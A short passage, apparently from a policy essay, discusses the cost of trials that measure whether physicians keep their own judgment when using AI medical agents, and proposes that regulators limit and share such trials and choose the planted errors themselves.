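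Developers will reasonably object that such trials are expensive. Detecting a serious fall in self-reliance could take about 320 physicians, or fewer with more planted errors, which is still a lot for a small company. A regulator could limit the requirement to agents whose mistakes can kill, and let several developers share a panel of physicians. The regulator should choose the planted errors itself from the agent's test results, because a developer would have an incentive to choose obvious ones.
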